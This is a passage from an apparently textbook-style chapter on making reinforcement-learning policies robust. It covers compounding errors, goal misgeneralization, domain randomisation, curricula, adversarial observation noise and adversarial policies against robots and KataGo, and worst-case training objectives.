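Suppose the policy corrects errors only up to a distance of 1, because it met no larger errors in training, and that beyond this its poor actions multiply the error by 1.2 at each step. With d = 0.11, the error would have settled at 1.1, but it passes 1 after 23 steps and is above 50 about 20 steps later. Doubling the change from 0.05 to 0.10 was harmless, but a further 0.01 caused complete failure. Sharp drops like those in the invented cart-pole table can occur wherever a policy has learnt to recover only from small errors.

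The same model explains why some policies tolerate small changes. The simulation lemma allows for the worst case, in which a single diversion loses all the remaining reward, but a policy that constantly corrects its course may lose almost none.

Li and colleagues suggest that errors compound in this way on tasks that chain two to four skills, where π0.5's success rate was 21 percentage points lower than on single skills. The share of all episodes that failed and included a collision rose from 10 to 23 per cent, while the share that succeeded despite a collision stayed at 9 per cent. That fits the idea of a robot drifting into unfamiliar states, but a longer task also offers more chances to fail. Recording the robot's states would give better evidence. If errors are compounding, the states should resemble the training data at first, then move steadily away from it before the failure.

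### Lost competence or the wrong goal

Sometimes a policy scores badly even though the skills it learnt still work. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it and continued skilfully to the end of the level.

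In training, getting the coin and getting to the end had earned exactly the same reward, so the agent could not have learned from the rewards which one was intended. This resembles the false clue in *Pong*, except that the *Pong* agent can no longer return the ball, while the CoinRun agent still has all the skills needed to fetch the coin but uses them to go somewhere else.

The return can't distinguish these failures, because an agent that falls into the first pit and an agent that runs past the coin both receive nothing. The engineer should therefore record several outcomes of each episode, such as whether the agent survived, how far it got, and whether it collected the coin. If survival and distance barely drop while the agent collects fewer coins, the policy is still competent but has the wrong goal.

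To fix that, training has to include levels where the coin and the end of the level are in different places, so that only one of the two goals is rewarded. More practice at jumping won't help. The distinction also matters for safety, because a robot that falls over usually stops, while one that competently does the wrong thing keeps going.

### Is it fair to test on changes the policy never saw?

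One can object that these tests evaluate a policy on something it was not trained to do. The training objective contains only the return on the training variant, so if two policies both score 500 on the one-metre pole, it does not favour the one that also balances a longer pole. Similarly, if an agent never saw a stationary car in training, its score of zero on the altered *Freeway* may be due more to the training set than to the algorithm.

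This objection is largely right about blame, and it is a good reason not to treat failures under extreme changes as defects. Results on the easier games address only part of it. The agents can't have failed there because the task became too hard, but the screens were still new to them.

The test is still necessary despite this objection, because every real use involves some variation that training left out. The robot with the mouse battery would have had an 83-millisecond delay even if no one had simulated it. Its owner needs to know how such a delay affects the policy, regardless of who would be at fault for a failure.

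The objection does affect the choice of range. The engineer should first measure the real variation by logging delays, sensor errors, loads and wear on the actual machine, and then test somewhat beyond it. If the logs show pole lengths between 0.95 and 1.1 metres, a policy that fails at 1.2 is probably good enough, provided it also works with the logged delays and sensor errors at the same time. If the policy fails inside the logged range, the engineer can reduce the variation by maintaining the machine better, switch to another policy, or retrain with that variation included.

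## Training on varied environments

If a policy fails under conditions it meets in real use, the most direct fix is to train it under those conditions. Domain randomisation does this by drawing a new variant of the environment at random for each episode, usually in a simulator, where properties such as mass and friction are easy to change. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to images. They trained an object detector only on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They argued that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may be just one more variation for the network.

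### A different objective

Ordinary training on a variant x₀ looks for the policy π with the highest J(π, x₀). Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest

average of J(π, x), with x drawn from p,

where p is a distribution over variants that the engineer chooses. The training algorithm can stay the same, since only the draw at the start of each episode is new.

Suppose one policy scores 500 on the one-metre pole and 130 on the 1.2-metre pole, while another scores 480 on both. Training on the one-metre pole alone favours the first policy, but training on an even mixture favours the second, which averages 480 against 315. The new objective rewards robustness that the old one didn't measure, although the favoured policy scores 20 points lower on the original pole.

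The engineer must decide which factors to vary, how widely to vary them, and whether to identify the current variant in the policy's input. Poor choices can leave the policy as fragile as before or prevent training from succeeding.

### Fixed ranges

The simplest form sets a range for each factor and keeps that range fixed throughout training. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, tested this on a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, which ranged from a quarter to four times its default. They barely calibrated the simulator, and the real joints moved noticeably differently from the simulated ones.

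| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, with memory | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Randomised, sees the last eight states and actions | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Randomised, no memory | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Not randomised, no memory | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

Randomisation clearly mattered, since the policy trained without it never succeeded on the real arm. The advantage of memory is less certain, because the difference between 0.89 and 0.67 is only about one and a half times its standard error. That standard error includes chance variation between trials but not differences between training runs.

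Peng and colleagues then retrained the policy that had memory, holding one factor constant each time. Its real-world success rate fell to 0.64 with fixed masses, 0.48 with fixed puck friction, 0.29 with fixed timing between actions and 0.25 without sensor noise. Timing and noise thus mattered more than mass and friction, the factors an engineer might consider first for a pushing task.

Some tasks need no randomisation. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained two policies for a real cart-pole, one to swing the pole up from hanging and one to balance it. They trained the balancing policy in an accurate simulation with fixed settings. It worked on the real machine straight away and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. The swing-up policy also worked in simulation, but on the real machine it switched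 the motor between −10 and +10 volts in under 0.05 seconds and broke a wheel within about two seconds. Xu and Tran then smoothed the voltage with a filter, used a sensitivity analysis to choose which factors to randomise, and widened the ranges gradually. The new policy swung the pole high enough for the balancing policy to take over in every experiment. The filter directly prevents the violent switching, so these results don't show how much randomisation contributed.

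How often training draws each value in a range matters as well as where the range starts and ends. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if training almost never draws values near it. Peng and colleagues varied the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5. An even draw would fall below 0.5 only 8 per cent of the time. They drew the logarithm evenly instead, which raises the share to 41 per cent. A simulator's default sampling can also distort the distribution. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a simulator that draws static and sliding friction separately, then lowers the sliding value to match the static one whenever it is higher, so the two are exactly equal in many draws. The researchers fixed this by drawing the sliding friction first and then drawing the static friction from the values above it.

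*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics first and randomising only the uncertainty that remains, because very wide ranges produce cautious policies that lose precision even on the normal robot. Some methods use real data to set the distribution. One of them, SimOpt, adjusts it until simulated movements match recorded ones, as *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to use real data. When N candidate simulators are weighted evenly, the known upper bound on the loss in the real world grows as N³ log N. Doubling N therefore multiplies the bound by more than eight, although the actual loss may grow much more slowly.

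### Ranges that widen automatically

Choosing dozens of ranges by hand is slow, and the right ranges may change with the hardware. OpenAI trained its robot hand with automatic domain randomisation, which adjusts the ranges during training (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Training begins with every factor fixed at its measured value. In some episodes, the program sets one factor to an end of its current range and draws the others at random. After enough episodes at that end, it averages the policy's performance over them. It moves the end outwards by one step if the average is above an upper threshold, and inwards if the average is below a lower one.

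The researchers compared policies on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 successes in a row. The widths below are geometric averages over all factors, computed from the paper's figures and scaled so that the narrowest automatic ranges equal 1.

| Ranges | Width | Training days | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
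| Set by hand | at most 1.7 | 13.8 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early | 1.0 | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, middle | 2.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, late | 2.7 | 13.8 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, long run | 3.3 | much longer | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, longest run | 3.6 | much longer | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fair comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the late automatic ones, because those policies had the same training time and hyperparameters. They scored about the same in simulation, but the policy trained with automatic ranges did five times as well on the real hand. The other rows are harder to interpret because training time grew along with the ranges. Each policy also had only ten trials on the real hand.

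A policy from the team's previous project shows how easily hand-tuned ranges go out of date. It averaged 18.8 successes in that project, but when the researchers ran the same frozen policy again after changing the physical set-up, it averaged 4.0.

On the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed a full 43-step sequence in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six. In those trials, sensors in the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the angles were estimated from camera images instead, the policy never completed the sequence. Training took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

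### Procedurally generated levels

A program can also vary the whole layout of an environment by building each level of a game from a random seed. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced *CoinRun*, the platform game with a coin at the end, and used it to measure how many training levels an agent needs. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, for 256 million steps each, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Agents that played a new level in every episode, about two million in all, did best on the test.

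Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games, with up to 100,000 levels. Closing the generalization gap took as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where finishing one level led to the next. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learnt almost nothing about the game in general.

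These numbers don't apply to a family of poles, because the poles differ only in length, while levels differ in layout, obstacles and appearance. About ten starting states were enough for the Acrobot policies of Zhang and colleagues. To find how many variants a particular family needs, an engineer can train policies on 5, 10, 20 and 40 variants and test each policy on the same held-out variants. Once the training and test scores meet, more variety of the same kind will add little.

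If more levels aren't available, other changes can raise the test score. With 500 *CoinRun* levels, the score improved with each of three changes, which were a penalty on large weights, random coloured rectangles over the image, and batch normalisation (rescaling features inside the network). Randomly replacing some of the agent's actions, or rewarding it for less predictable behaviour, helped more than any of these.

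### Choosing variants of suitable difficulty

Sampling variants at random wastes effort when most are still too hard for the agent to learn from. A curriculum starts with easier variants and moves to harder ones as the agent improves. Automatic widening is one kind of curriculum, and Xu and Tran's gradual schedule is a simpler one.

Many curricula assume that variants with similar settings are similarly difficult. This is reasonable for pole lengths but can fail badly in a maze, where two goals may be two squares apart but separated by a wall, so that reaching the second takes a long detour. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Measurable Task Representation Learning*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) address this by learning a measure of distance between tasks.

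The method runs the current policy on many tasks and trains a network to compress each step into a short list of numbers. Other networks are trained to predict the reward and the next state from that list. The method combines the lists from a whole episode into a description of the task, so tasks with similar rewards and movements get similar descriptions, even if their coordinates differ. Another network converts descriptions back into settings, such as the positions of a goal and a key.

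To create a new task, the program moves from the description z of a task that the agent can do towards the description of the target:

z_new = αz_target + (1 − α)z.

The maze experiments used α = 0.9. This method works only after the agent has succeeded on the target at least once, because until then the target has no meaningful description. Before that first success, the program randomly shifts the settings of the mastered tasks closest to the target.

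Wen and colleagues tested the method on eight grid mazes and one maze with continuous movement, using five seeds for each. On the grid mazes, it reached a return of 0.75 on the target sooner than seven alternatives, including training only on the target and sampling tasks uniformly at random. In one maze, another curriculum moved the goal straight towards the target until a wall blocked it, while the new method moved the goal through the gap.

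However, only a quarter of the grid-maze training tasks came from the curriculum, and the rest were drawn uniformly at random. When the researchers raised the curriculum's share to three quarters or more, learning became much slower. A curriculum therefore seems to work best when added to broad variety. The experiments measure success on one hard target, so they are evidence about training robustness and not about how well the final policy handles a whole family of tasks.

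### The hidden information in a new variant

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) explains why a policy can be perfect on every training variant and still perform poorly on a new one. It gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can peek through the windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a map. With enough practice, it reads the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it reads new maps correctly only 80 per cent of the time, peeking would be the better strategy in a new zoo, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

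The map contains all the information needed, so by the usual definition nothing is hidden. What the robot lacks is the knowledge to read that map. After training on limited data D, many possible environments M remain consistent with what the agent has seen. If P(M|D) gives their probabilities, the expected return in the new environment is

average of J_M(π), with M drawn from P(M|D),

where J_M(π) is the policy's return if M is the true environment. This has the same form as the objective of domain randomisation, except that the distribution reflects what the training data leave open instead of ranges that someone chose. The agent can't observe which M is true, so a fully observed task has become one with hidden information.

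Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the effect with pictures of clothing. The agent guesses what a picture shows, loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose a new picture has, on the evidence, a 0.6 probability of being a shirt, 0.3 of being a coat and 0.1 of being a dress, and the episode ends after 20 guesses. A policy that always answers "shirt" loses 20 points in 40 per cent of episodes, or 8 on average. A policy that tries the labels in order of probability loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points on average. The best policy without memory guesses at random, choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, and loses about 1.7.

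On the training pictures, all these strategies can do equally well because the first guess is always right, so standard training does not reward the agent for changing its answer after a mistake. In the experiment, a deep Q-learning agent repeated the same wrong guess, and versions that changed their guess did better on new pictures. This may also partly explain why random actions helped in *CoinRun*. Similarly, a policy trained on one pole never has to measure how far the pole moves after a push, because the response is always the same.

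As a remedy, Ghosh and colleagues train four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalise each for disagreeing with a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels per game and five seeds, the method beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and equalled it in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's score on new levels fell below the untrained policy's during training, but the new method avoided this decline.

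Combining policies doesn't always help. The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group averaged the outputs of five *CoinRun* agents and found no significant reduction in fatal accidents. The researchers suspect that the averaged agent switched between plans mid-jump. The penalty for disagreement may reduce this problem, but the two experiments measured different things.

### Policies that know or infer the variant

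Engineers can remove some of the hidden information by giving the policy the context, such as the pole's length. Biedenkapp notes that most researchers add the context to the observations, and that this can require vastly different hyperparameters. An alternative is a hypernetwork, a second network that takes the context and produces weights for the policy. Either way, the machine must be able to measure the context during use.

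If the policy can't observe which variant of the environment it is in, a policy with memory can infer it from the results of its own actions. To make this easier to learn, Peng and colleagues gave the critic the true masses and frictions during training, while the policy received only its usual noisy readings. They could do this because the critic isn't needed once training ends.

The robot hand provides the best evidence that such policies adapt. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds for later ones. A more convenient grip could explain that improvement, but when the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, leaving the hand and cube as they were, the next flips slowed again before recovering. The memory therefore held useful information about that particular hand and cube. When the researchers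 disabled a random joint during a trial, failures rose sharply and then gradually became less common.

This adaptation happens with frozen weights, so it counts as zero-shot transfer. The policy is most likely to drop the cube in the first few seconds, before it has identified which variant it is in. A balancing robot may fall in that time.

### What variety costs in training

OpenAI's researchers also trained block-turning policies from scratch on four fixed sets of ranges. Training took longer when the ranges were wider, and the run whose ranges started narrow and then widened made progress much faster than all four. The researchers suspect that with wide enough ranges on a hard enough task, training from scratch would never succeed.

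Training on varied environments also requires a more capable network and algorithm. A small network that had learnt *CoinRun* failed almost completely when trained on Procgen, while larger networks did well. The Rainbow agent learnt nothing useful on Procgen with its default settings. It improved greatly after Cobbe and colleagues averaged its updates over eight parallel workers, which suggests that the varied levels had made single updates too noisy.

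More variety sometimes makes training easier. In many Procgen games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels raised the score on the training levels too. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels acted as a curriculum. On the bicycle robot, starting episodes at random speeds helped the agent discover stable forward motion almost immediately.

Even when training succeeds, a single policy may have to compromise between variants. Suppose the ideal push on variant x has strength x, and a policy that pushes with strength u scores 1 − (u − x)². The variants are spread evenly from −w to w. A policy that can't detect which variant it is in does best with u = 0, and its average score is 1 − w²/3.

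| Half-width w | Average, variant unknown | Score at the ends of the range | Average with two policies, one per half | Average with the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The loss is small for a modest range but quadruples when the width doubles, so splitting the range between two policies cuts it to a quarter. In the table, an average score of 0.73 hides scores of only 0.19 for the variants at the ends of the range. Having to compromise between variants may be one reason why a single policy did worse than separate policies in the experiments of Cho and colleagues.

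To diagnose these problems, the engineer needs a learning curve for each of several fixed variants of the environment, as well as the average. To produce these curves, the program regularly tests a frozen copy of the policy on, say, five pole lengths.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The average barely rises, although training on the central variant alone succeeds | The range is too wide for an untrained policy | Start narrow and widen as the scores allow |
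| The average levels off, and some variants improve only when others get worse | The policy is compromising | Add the context or a memory, or split the range |
| Training scores fall as variants are added, and a larger network restores them | The network is too small | Keep the larger network |
| The average is high but one or two variants stay flat | The average is hiding failures | Train on those variants alone, then draw them more often or give them their own policy |
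| Training variants do well, but new ones from the same range do badly | There are too few variants | Add more |

The return during training can be misleading. When the ranges widen automatically, the task gets harder as the policy improves, so the return may stay flat despite the progress. Even with fixed ranges, the policy with the higher training return can be the less robust one. *GzDRL* compared two policies that balance a pendulum on a simulated quadcopter. One was trained with fixed physics, and the other with masses, inertia and motor delays that varied by up to 10 per cent. The second had a lower return during training (398 against 428) but a much higher one in 1,000 test episodes with varied physics (643 against 440).

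If the curves show that the agent fails on a few variants and the engineer cares about the worst one, sampling those variants more often may not be enough. The engineer can instead change the objective from average performance across variants to performance on the worst variant.

### Variety along the wrong factors

Training a policy on many masses and frictions may not prepare it for a soft floor. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained policies for TOCABI, a humanoid robot weighing about 100 kilograms. They used standard domain randomisation, varying friction, masses, motor properties, delays and sensor noise. On the uneven, slippery laboratory floor, the robot walked about as well with these policies as with those trained by other methods. On a gym mat six centimetres thick, it fell with the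 policy from every training seed.

Simulated tests showed the same pattern. When the researchers added springiness to the joints, which was never part of training, two of the three policies collapsed and the third stood still. On soft, rough ground with altered feet, all three fell within six seconds.

Cha and colleagues explain the limit of randomisation with the equations of motion. Changing a mass or a friction coefficient has the same effect on the robot as adding a torque at its joints that depends on how the robot is moving. Randomisation covers only the extra torques that the simulator's formulas can produce. If the formulas leave out springy joints, no range of masses will reproduce their effect.

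Their alternative adds torques from a small neural network with random weights, redrawn for each episode. The network produces a wide variety of disturbances that depend on the robot's state, without modelling any particular fault. OpenAI's team had earlier used random networks in a similar way. On TOCABI, the policies from all training seeds crossed the gym mat. In the simulated test with springy joints, they still moved forward, but averaged only 0.36 metres per second when told to walk at 0.8.

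The comparison probably makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. In the same series of tests, before the researchers changed anything, the policies trained with standard randomisation reached only 0.42 metres per second, while the new ones reached 0.83. The standard policies may therefore already have been weak, perhaps because their randomisation ranges were too wide.

Varying one factor in training can still protect against a different change that has a similar effect. Peng and colleagues trained their robot arm on a wide range of friction values. When they taped a packet of crisps under the puck, which lowered its friction, the arm still succeeded in 91 per cent of trials. OpenAI's robot hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with several fingers tied together, although the researchers didn't measure how often it succeeded.

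Not every factor is worth varying. The bicycle researchers found that randomising the strength of the motor controllers had no clear benefit on the real robot. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared five factors for vision-language-action models. Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the backgrounds, lighting or clutter on the table, and varying all five worked best.

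An engineer can estimate how well a policy will handle changes missing from its training by leaving one factor out and testing on it. For the cart-pole, the engineer could train on varied lengths and masses, then test with a delay of 0.02 seconds added to each push. If the policy fails, the engineer should add delays to the training mixture and repeat the test with another factor left out. A policy that keeps failing on whichever factor is left out will probably also fail on one that nobody thought to include.

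## Finding worst-case changes and training against them

A policy that copes with most small changes may still fail badly under a few. Suppose a policy scores 500 under 999 of every 1,000 changes and 0 under the other one. Its average is 499.5, and 59 random tests have only a 6 per cent chance of finding the failure. Such a policy may be good enough if every episode brings a new change, but not if the harmful change is a permanent feature of one customer's machine or an opponent is looking for it.

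Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, measured how much worse a chosen change can be than a random one. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup, they added up to three items to the kitchen before play began, such as an onion on an empty counter. Each item went somewhere a player could have put it during a normal game. In one kitchen, the agents averaged 366 points normally, 235 with randomly placed items and 121 with items chosen to disturb them.

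To find the harmful placements, the researchers recorded normal games and used the gradient of the agent's own network to estimate how much each item would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions. They then combined the items with the largest estimated effects.

### Noise chosen to do harm

Most research on worst-case changes alters the agent's observations. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, replaces the observation o with

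o + ε · sign(∇L),

where L is a loss that grows as the policy moves away from its preferred action, ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the observation, and ε is the largest change allowed in any reading. Every reading moves by ε in whichever direction hurts more.

Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects mostly cancel. Suppose the observation has n readings, and changing any one of them by ε shifts an action's score by w. If all the changes push the score the same way, it shifts by nw. If their directions are random, the typical shift is √n · w. Chosen noise is therefore √n times as strong, which is twice as strong for the cart-pole's four readings and 84 times as strong for a camera image of 84 by 84 pixels. A policy that tolerates random noise in its images may have almost no protection against chosen noise.

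*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of noise on agents from the Dreamer family. On ten robot-arm tasks, Dreamer's success rate, averaged over several noise sizes, was 0.916 with random noise and 0.548 with one kind of chosen noise. On four other tasks, Dreamer did better when the attack altered fewer images. Its average score was 0.585 of the maximum with every image altered, 0.803 with every second image altered and 0.963 with every sixth, apparently because clean images let the agent's memory recover.

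These attacks had full access to the agent's network and could change its camera images during the episode. Few real attackers can do that, and wear and weather are unlikely to produce such precise patterns.

### An opponent that wins by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried a more realistic attack in *Adversarial Policies*. They trained an opponent to act in the same environment as the victim, so the victim observed only things that could really happen there. The victims were simulated robots that another team had trained to play two-player games, including a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The robots had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents, which should have prepared them for hostile behaviour.

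The researchers froze each victim and trained an adversary against it with PPO. A frozen victim is part of the adversary's environment, so this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many as the victim, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

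In the running game, the adversary won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It lay on the ground in a contorted position the whole time, and the runner fell over without being touched. In the penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground, and the kicker often failed to score.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain this. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the running games. The researchers then blindfolded the runner by replacing its readings of the opponent's position with fixed values from a typical start. The blindfolded runner won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary, although it did worse against a normal blocker:

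| Runner | Games won by a normal blocker | Games won by the original adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Blindfolded | 78% | about 1% |
| Retrained against both opponents | 57% | about 10% |

The adversary therefore won by changing what the runner observed. The runner's network had learnt to use its opponent's position, which helps in normal games, but some positions caused the network to choose disastrous actions.

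The attack had limits. In sumo, where falling over loses the match, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. It beat one victim in 88 per cent of matches by making it fall, but did worse than normal opponents against the other two. It also did much worse when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest this was because the adversary had fewer joint positions to confuse its victim with. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Gleave said another possible reason is that four-legged robots are harder to topple.

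Retraining protected the runner against the original adversary but made it play somewhat worse in normal games (last row of the table). When the researchers trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. Retraining had stopped the runner from being confused, but the new adversary could still beat it by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

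### Superhuman Go programs

These robots were arguably not very good at their games, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Their first adversary, trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, got the network to end the game too early and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo didn't search. After the researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule, a second adversary, trained with less than 14 per cent of KataGo's compute, found a deeper weakness. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated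 as safe, and then captured the whole ring. This adversary lost to human amateurs, but it won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting and 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

KataGo learnt by playing against itself, so its opponent always shared its strengths and blind spots, and it rarely met positions it misjudged. Getting better at normal Go did little to correct those errors.

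Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added hand-written ring positions to a small share of its training games. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which they alternately trained a defender and an attacker, and they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained fresh adversaries against each defended program:

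| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
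| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against at least one new adversary, usually through another version of the ring attack. Human players find these versions equally easy to handle, but the programs had learnt to defend only against particular shapes. The defences still made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the institute FAR.AI, reports that an adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network, but only 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions.

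A policy can look robust because the adversary testing it was poorly trained. In the nine rounds, some intermediate defenders rarely lost to their own adversaries, but the last adversary beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. An engineer should therefore train several adversaries with different seeds before concluding that a policy has no serious weakness.

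Training an opponent isn't always necessary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which an existing policy does badly. An engineer could use a search like this to test combinations of friction, load and delay.

### Maximising the lowest return

Training for the worst case needs a different objective. In a robust Markov decision process, the engineer specifies a set U of environments, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy π with the highest

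minimum of J(π, x), over all x in U.

Domain randomisation uses the average of the same returns instead. The choice can reverse which action is best. Suppose an agent has two actions with these rewards:

| | Normal | Disturbed | Worst case | Average if a share q of episodes is disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 − 8q |
| Action 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 − q |

Action 2 has the better worst-case score, 7 compared with 2. Action 1 has the higher average until q exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent, when 10 − 8q falls below 8 − q. If only 10 per cent of episodes are disturbed, action 1 averages 9.2 and action 2 averages 7.9. Choosing action 2 then lowers the average by 1.3 points per episode but ensures that the score never falls below 7. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether a score of 2 means, say, a late parcel or a broken robot.

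For tasks with many steps, the usual method works backwards from the value of the next state:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(u) V(u) ].

The agent picks the action a, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst transition probabilities P from the set allowed for that state and action. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. If the opponent can move 0.05 of the probability from the first state to the second, the agent must use 85 instead of 90 as the expected value of the next state.

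This equation lets the opponent choose again in every state. The pole could change to whatever length makes balancing hardest at that moment, although a real pole keeps the same length throughout an episode. The policy is therefore trained for environments that can't exist, which makes it more cautious than necessary. Making the opponent choose one environment for the whole episode removes this excess caution, but finding the best policy is then computationally hard in general. With large neural networks, even the simpler state-by-state version needs approximations.

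### Practical training methods

**An opponent that applies forces.** *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains a simulated robot's policy against an opponent that pushes on parts of the robot's body and earns the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between improving the policy against a fixed opponent and improving the opponent against a fixed policy. When the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction, these policies did better than ones trained without an opponent. This fits the explanation by Cha and colleagues that a changed mass acts like an extra torque. The engineer has to choose where the opponent can push and how hard, and these choices determine which changes the policy is prepared for.

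EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the policy on randomly drawn variants and updates it using only the worst episodes, such as the worst 10 per cent. This is a compromise between optimising the average and optimising the minimum. In the example with two actions, suppose 10 per cent of variants are disturbed and training uses the worst 20 per cent. Half of these are disturbed, so action 1 averages 6 and action 2 averages 7.5. Action 2 has the higher average as long as the share used for training is below 35 per cent. The method relies on the engineer's distribution containing the harmful variants often enough for training to draw them. It also wastes data, because at a 10 per cent share it takes 1,000 episodes to get 100 useful ones.

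**Smoothing against observation noise.** Other methods train the policy to keep its choice of action when its observations change slightly. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, gives the extra loss term of one such method, SA-DDQN. If a* is the preferred action for the true observation s, the term is

max( largest value of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c ),

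where ŝ is any observation within a distance ε of s, and a is any action other than a*. Training pushes this term down until a* beats every alternative by at least c, whatever the noise. With c = 1, a lead of 0.5 adds to the loss, but a lead of 2 needs no further improvement. A similar method, RADIAL, calculates upper and lower limits on each action's value under all allowed noise, and penalises overlaps that could make the agent switch to a worse action. Both methods assume that the physics stays the same and that no reading changes by more than ε.

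**An entropy bonus.** Soft actor-critic and similar algorithms reward a policy for being unpredictable as well as for its return. The bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy,

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

which is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and highest for one that chooses evenly. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved that this gives a form of robustness.

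A task with one step shows why. Let an opponent lower the reward of each action a by c(a), as long as the sum of e^c(a) over all actions is at most e^B, where B is the opponent's budget. The most harmful choice is c(a) = B + log π(a), which leaves the agent with

Σ π(a) r(a) + H(π) − B.

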